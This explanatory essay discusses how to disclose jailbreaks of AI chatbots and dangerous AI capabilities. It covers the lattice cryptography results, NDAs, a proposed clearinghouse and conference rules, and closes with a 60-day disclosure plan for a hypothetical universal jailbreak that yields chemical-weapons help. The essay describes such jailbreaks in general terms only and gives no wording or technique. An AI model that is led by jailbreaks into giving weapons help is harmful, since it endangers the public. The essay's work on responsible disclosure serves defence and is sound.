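When a software flaw becomes public, customers learn that they need to install the patch, whereas a chatbot's users have nothing to install. Users and governments may want to know that the chatbot's safeguards failed, but they don't need the wording of the jailbreak. Other developers and the researchers who test models do need it, and whoever found the jailbreak can send it to them privately.

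If researchers publish a jailbreak's exact wording, an attacker could paste it into a chatbot. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help with weapons and attack planning, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Once every developer has blocked the exact wording, publishing it is less dangerous, but it may still help someone find a variant that works.

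The software approach to disclosure therefore suits jailbreaks of closed chatbots fairly well, as long as all the developers respond and the finder withholds the jailbreak's wording. It is a poor guide for open-weight models, and for dangerous capabilities it leaves out most of the people who could do something about them.

### Anthropic's lattice results, November 2026

Companies also have to decide how to share dangerous findings made with their own models. Anthropic faced this decision in November 2026 with a set of results on *lattice cryptography*, a family of methods meant to protect data from future quantum computers. An unreleased Claude model had found a quantum attack on the mathematics behind two US government standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

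The attack is far from practical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards with this attack would take more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits and vastly more computation than older attacks need. The result matters because it suggests that scaling the standards up in a certain way would add less security than experts had believed. The panel also expects the attack to improve.

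*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published four papers on 30 November. CIRG released its assessment the same day, so readers could see how seriously outside experts took the finding. Anthropic had followed a similar procedure for its attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* explains that the company shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June and timed the announcement on a public standards mailing list to coincide with the release of its results.

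#### Two weeks of rumours

The embargo on the lattice papers was short, but news of it leaked. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, says Anthropic first planned to publish on 25 November and postponed twice. About 20 lattice specialists had met at MIT before the company sent out a package of roughly 26 results. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026) reports that Drake considers the leaks accidental and blames them on there being too many reviewers, who used Slack instead of encrypted messages.

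People who heard that a finding existed guessed what it was. Some claimed that an AI company could now factor very large numbers quickly, which would break much of the encryption on the internet. Pearl (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way* that one social media user called the likely results "apocalyptic". The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase told the public that it knew of no specific, immediate threat.

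CIRG's launch on 29 November probably added to the excitement. Steve Weis, a security researcher at Anthropic, announced the group, then had to explain that it was independent of the company and that his post was not a hint (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*).

A short notice on 16 November might have prevented some of this. Anthropic could have said that it would publish theoretical results on lattices in two weeks and that the results did not threaten current systems. Project Zero now gives similar notice by announcing which product has a flaw. But Anthropic could not honestly have said there was nothing else to worry about.

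#### The findings that stayed secret

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. Pearl had concluded on 30 November that the lattice papers explained the rumours, but some of the rumours may have come from these unrelated findings.

The two companies handled these weaknesses very differently from the lattice results. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say there is no immediate threat to the public. The new post-quantum standards already provide a replacement, but switching takes a long time. Both companies now aim to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

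It makes sense to publish an impractical attack in full and withhold one on systems people still use. The announcement also gives everyone a reason to switch sooner without showing how the attack works. But the companies gave no date or condition for releasing the methods, and outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are. Two companies found such weaknesses separately, so a third may well do the same. Both companies are therefore also strengthening the safeguards on their models to stop users from developing new attacks on widely used cryptography.

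### Four positions on publishing

People who post jailbreaks on X as soon as they find them take the most open position. Their best argument is that universal jailbreaks are so common that hiding one protects very little, while a public demonstration shows customers and governments that a company's safeguards don't work. The demonstration may also embarrass the company into fixing them.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) makes a related case for open research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that people should trust a system because it has survived serious attacks, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside a few laboratories. But she calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use, particularly if people need time to respond.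 That exception would surely cover a jailbreak that helps someone make a chemical weapon, while immediate publication is easier to defend for one that only produces rude jokes.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to be able to publish once a flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, and describe an embargo of a few months as the older norm in cybersecurity. A deadline gives a slow developer a reason to act, guarantees credit for the finder, and lets the public learn how long repairs take. But the deadline may arrive before any defence exists, as it would for downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

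A stricter approach is to publish the result but restrict access to the method. Microsoft's researchers did this when they published their DNA-screening study and let IBBIS decide who could see the dangerous data. Anthropic and OpenAI have done something similar with their unpublished cryptography findings, though outsiders have no way to apply for access. The best argument for this approach is that most readers need only the result. They can learn that safeguards failed on several chatbots, and how often, without seeing a prompt. The main drawback is that fewer people can check the claim, so an independent tester should repeat the work.

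The weapons bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic come close to the most restrictive position, which is to tell only developers and perhaps governments. The argument for this position is strongest for biological weapons, because blocking a jailbreak after it has leaked will not stop an epidemic. But outsiders then cannot tell whether the developer fixed anything. Governments can also misjudge a report that outsiders cannot see, which may have happened with Fable 5. And a researcher in Brazil or India might reasonably ask why she should report to the American government in particular.

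For a severe jailbreak, the best policy is usually to publish the result by a fixed date but restrict access to the method. The date keeps pressure on developers, and the restriction matters most when the fix is incomplete, as it usually is. If defenders cannot yet counter a dangerous capability, it makes sense to tell only developers and governments, but somebody should set a date for reconsidering the secrecy.

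### Narrower NDAs and an independent clearinghouse

Researchers need the company's consent to follow that policy under the current weapons bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that the NDAs cover only full prompts and harmful answers. Participants could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could warn governments and other affected developers at any time.

Developers could object that even a general description may be enough for someone to work out the withheld details. Madhavapeddy's experiment with the web library showed how much an AI model can do with a rough idea of where to look. But an agreement could require the researcher to show the developer a draft and allow, say, two weeks for it to object to particular sentences. That would catch most hints without giving the developer a permanent veto.

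The two also want developers to accept reports all year, instead of in windows of a month or two, and to publish the criteria they use to grade them. A researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics. The criteria need some care, because a detailed public list of the most dangerous biological answers would be an attention hazard.

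Their larger proposal is an independent clearinghouse. It would take reports from anyone who passed an identity check, grade them on one scale, and tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time under a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would pay and credit the finder, and publish figures on how common and severe jailbreaks were and how long each model's developer took to fix them.

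This would solve Leila's problem of having to persuade each company separately, but it has drawbacks:

- A collection of working jailbreaks would attract thieves, so the clearinghouse should delete what it no longer needs.
- Developers would pay for the bounties, which could make it reluctant to criticise them.
- Identity checks would put off people who work under pseudonyms, including some of the best jailbreakers.
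- A developer that ignores Leila could ignore the clearinghouse too, unless a law required it to answer.

None of these is a good reason to keep the present system. Developers already hold collections of jailbreaks, and they grade reports about their own products. CERT/CC has coordinated software disclosures since 1988, so a clearinghouse would have a precedent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see FLARE-AI, which can send reports to CERT/CC, as an early step towards one.

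CIRG is a small example from cryptography. According to Basis Desk, two researchers at the Swiss university EPFL started the initiative to coordinate AI companies, academics and the US standards agency. It assessed the lattice results within two weeks. But Otto points out that, as of 29 November, CIRG had not explained on its website how it chose cases or whether it had any formal authority. Drake says the organisers now want to set up a more formal version, ideally as an independent non-profit.

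CIRG has also asked AI companies to report which cryptographic systems their models failed to break, and how much effort they spent trying. Safety researchers could likewise report their failed jailbreak attempts and the effort they spent on them. If Leila reports that she spent 200 hours trying to jailbreak a model without success, its developer learns something, while an attacker learns very little.

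### The 2024 plan for dangerous capabilities

A clearinghouse for jailbreaks would still leave out findings that no developer can fix. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for these. A *finder*, such as a developer or an independent tester, would report evidence of a dangerous capability to a *coordinator*, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would pass the important reports to *defenders*, the government agencies, companies and others able to prepare for that danger. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public.

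In one of two hypothetical examples, a developer discovers before release that a model is good at cyberattacks. The government and AI developers then use the same ability to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In the other, somebody improves a free biological design tool so that it gives users real help designing pathogens. Nobody can withdraw the tool, so governments track progress in the field and gradually develop countermeasures.

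Under the plan, Congress would name the coordinator, strengthen reporting requirements and fund more government testing. Agencies would form working groups for particular risks, each with a lead agency. Developers would set up ways for independent researchers to report capabilities and prepare plans for responding to them.

The plan's main weakness is that it doesn't make clear what companies should report. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed independently complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. With vague definitions, companies afraid of punishment might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while those unsure of their legal protection might report too little. The plan took its definition from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

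A government might also prefer to use a capability rather than defend against it. The US National Security Agency kept an exploit for Microsoft Windows secret for years and used it for spying. Someone stole it, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft had released a patch. Many hospitals had still not installed the patch in May, when criminals used the exploit in the WannaCry attack and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. A coordinator should therefore belong to an agency whose main job is defence, and at least one organisation outside government should know how many reports it receives and what happens to them.

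### What the conferences require

The large academic conferences leave most of these decisions to authors. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist and rejects papers without one. The 2025 checklist included questions about possible harms to society and safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors could answer "no" if they explained why. Reviewers can refer a worrying paper to specialists in research ethics.

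ICML, another major machine learning conference, has required a statement about a paper's wider impact since 2024. Authors who see nothing unusual to discuss may use a stock sentence saying so, which would clearly be inadequate for a paper presenting a universal jailbreak. Neither the NeurIPS checklist nor the ICML statement has a specific question about whether the authors warned the affected developers.

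USENIX Security follows the practice of security researchers more closely. Since 2025 it has required every submission to discuss the ethics of the research. For a paper about a new flaw, this would normally include whom the authors told and when. The conference also expects authors to share their code and data or explain why they cannot, so Leila could withhold her prompts, but she would have to justify it.

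Academic timetables leave plenty of time for an embargo. Authors submit papers to NeurIPS in May and present them in December, so developers warned on the day of submission would have more than six months to respond before the presentation. But NeurIPS lets authors post papers online before the conference, and many do so immediately. A useful new rule would be to ask anyone submitting a jailbreak paper when they told each affected developer, and to ask them not to post the method before an agreed date.

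Reviewers become holders too, so authors should leave working prompts out of the submission and offer another way to verify the result.

### A talk in 60 days

Suppose Leila has found another universal jailbreak, and a security conference has accepted her talk, which is 60 days away. The jailbreak gets detailed help with chemical weapons from the models of three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Alder and Birch run their models only on their own servers. Cedar runs a chatbot but also lets anyone download its weights.

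Once Leila has enough evidence that the jailbreak works, she should stop testing and speak to a lawyer, because her tests may have broken the companies' terms of use. She then writes a full report with the prompts, how often they worked, and heavily redacted answers. She also writes a one-page summary that describes the result without the method.

She sends the full report to all three developers and CERT/CC on the same day. She should not sign an NDA with any of them before then, since it might prevent her from warning the others. Refusing to sign could cost her a bounty of tens of thousands of dollars.

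She labels the report TLP:AMBER+STRICT, so whoever opens her email can show it to the engineers who need it. She adds that nobody may put the report into an outside AI service or discuss it publicly before the talk, and that anyone who learns of a leak must tell the others immediately. The publication date moves only if she and at least two of the developers agree.

She also sends the summary to the UK's AI Security Institute and offers it the full report. The institute may not reply, but it has experts who can judge whether the answers are dangerous. If it confirmed that they are, other people could trust a talk that leaves out the evidence.

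| Day | What Leila does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sends the full report to Alder, Birch, Cedar and CERT/CC, and the summary to the institute |
| 7 | Asks CERT/CC and personal contacts to chase any developer that has not replied |
| 30 | Tests the three chatbots again, with the developers' permission, and reports what still works |
| 45 | Shows the developers her slides and gives them a week to object to specific details |
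| 60 | Gives the talk without the method |
| 150 | Publishes how long each developer took, and reviews what remains secret |

Sixty days should be enough for developers to add filters to the chatbots. Anthropic had Fable 5 back online with a new filter within three weeks. Allowing much longer would give the report more time to leak. If 15 people hold the full report and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of leaking it on any day, the report has a 64% chance of staying secret for 60 days. The developers should therefore install their filters as soon as they are ready, without waiting for the talk.

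Cedar can add a filter to its own chatbot and improve its next model, but it cannot repair the copies people have downloaded. Leila lets Cedar share a filter, but not the jailbreak itself, with other companies that run its model for customers. Delaying the talk would not help with the remaining copies, because their owners could remove the safeguards anyway. The main reason to keep the method secret is that someone could use a downloaded copy to develop variants of it and then try them on Alder and Birch.

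Leila can give the talk openly, under her own name, and allow it to be recorded. She does not need the Chatham House Rule or a closed room, because she will not tell the audience anything they could misuse. The title in the programme should be dull, perhaps "Measuring the reliability of chatbot safeguards".

In her slides, she states that one jailbreak worked on models from three developers and produced dangerous information about weapons, and she reports how often it worked before and after the fixes. She explains how she reported the jailbreak and how quickly the developers responded as a group. She also tells other researchers how to apply for the details, preferably through an independent body that checks who they are.

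Leila's slides leave out the prompts, the type of technique, and every screenshot of a harmful answer. They also leave out the developers' names until all three have fixed their chatbots, because if she named only the two that had finished, the audience could probably guess the third. She should also prepare for questions such as "Is it similar to last year's attack?", since she could easily reveal the type of technique by answering without thinking. No version of the slides should contain the method, because the organisers may distribute them early, as DEF CON did with the Boston students' slides.

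If Birch never replies, Leila still gives the talk. She can say that one developer did not respond, without naming it, and ask CERT/CC and the institute to keep trying to reach the developer. If the jailbreak leaks on day 40, she publishes the summary that day, and the developers switch on whatever filters they have, even crude ones that block some harmless questions.

The plan would be different if Leila had found a dangerous capability, for example that Cedar's downloadable model could break into hospital networks without any jailbreak. She would tell Cedar, mainly so that it could reconsider its next release. She would send her urgent reports to the institute, national cybersecurity agencies and the makers of the hospital software, who might need many months to find and patch the flaws the model could exploit. If they were not ready by day 60, she should give the conference a different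 talk.
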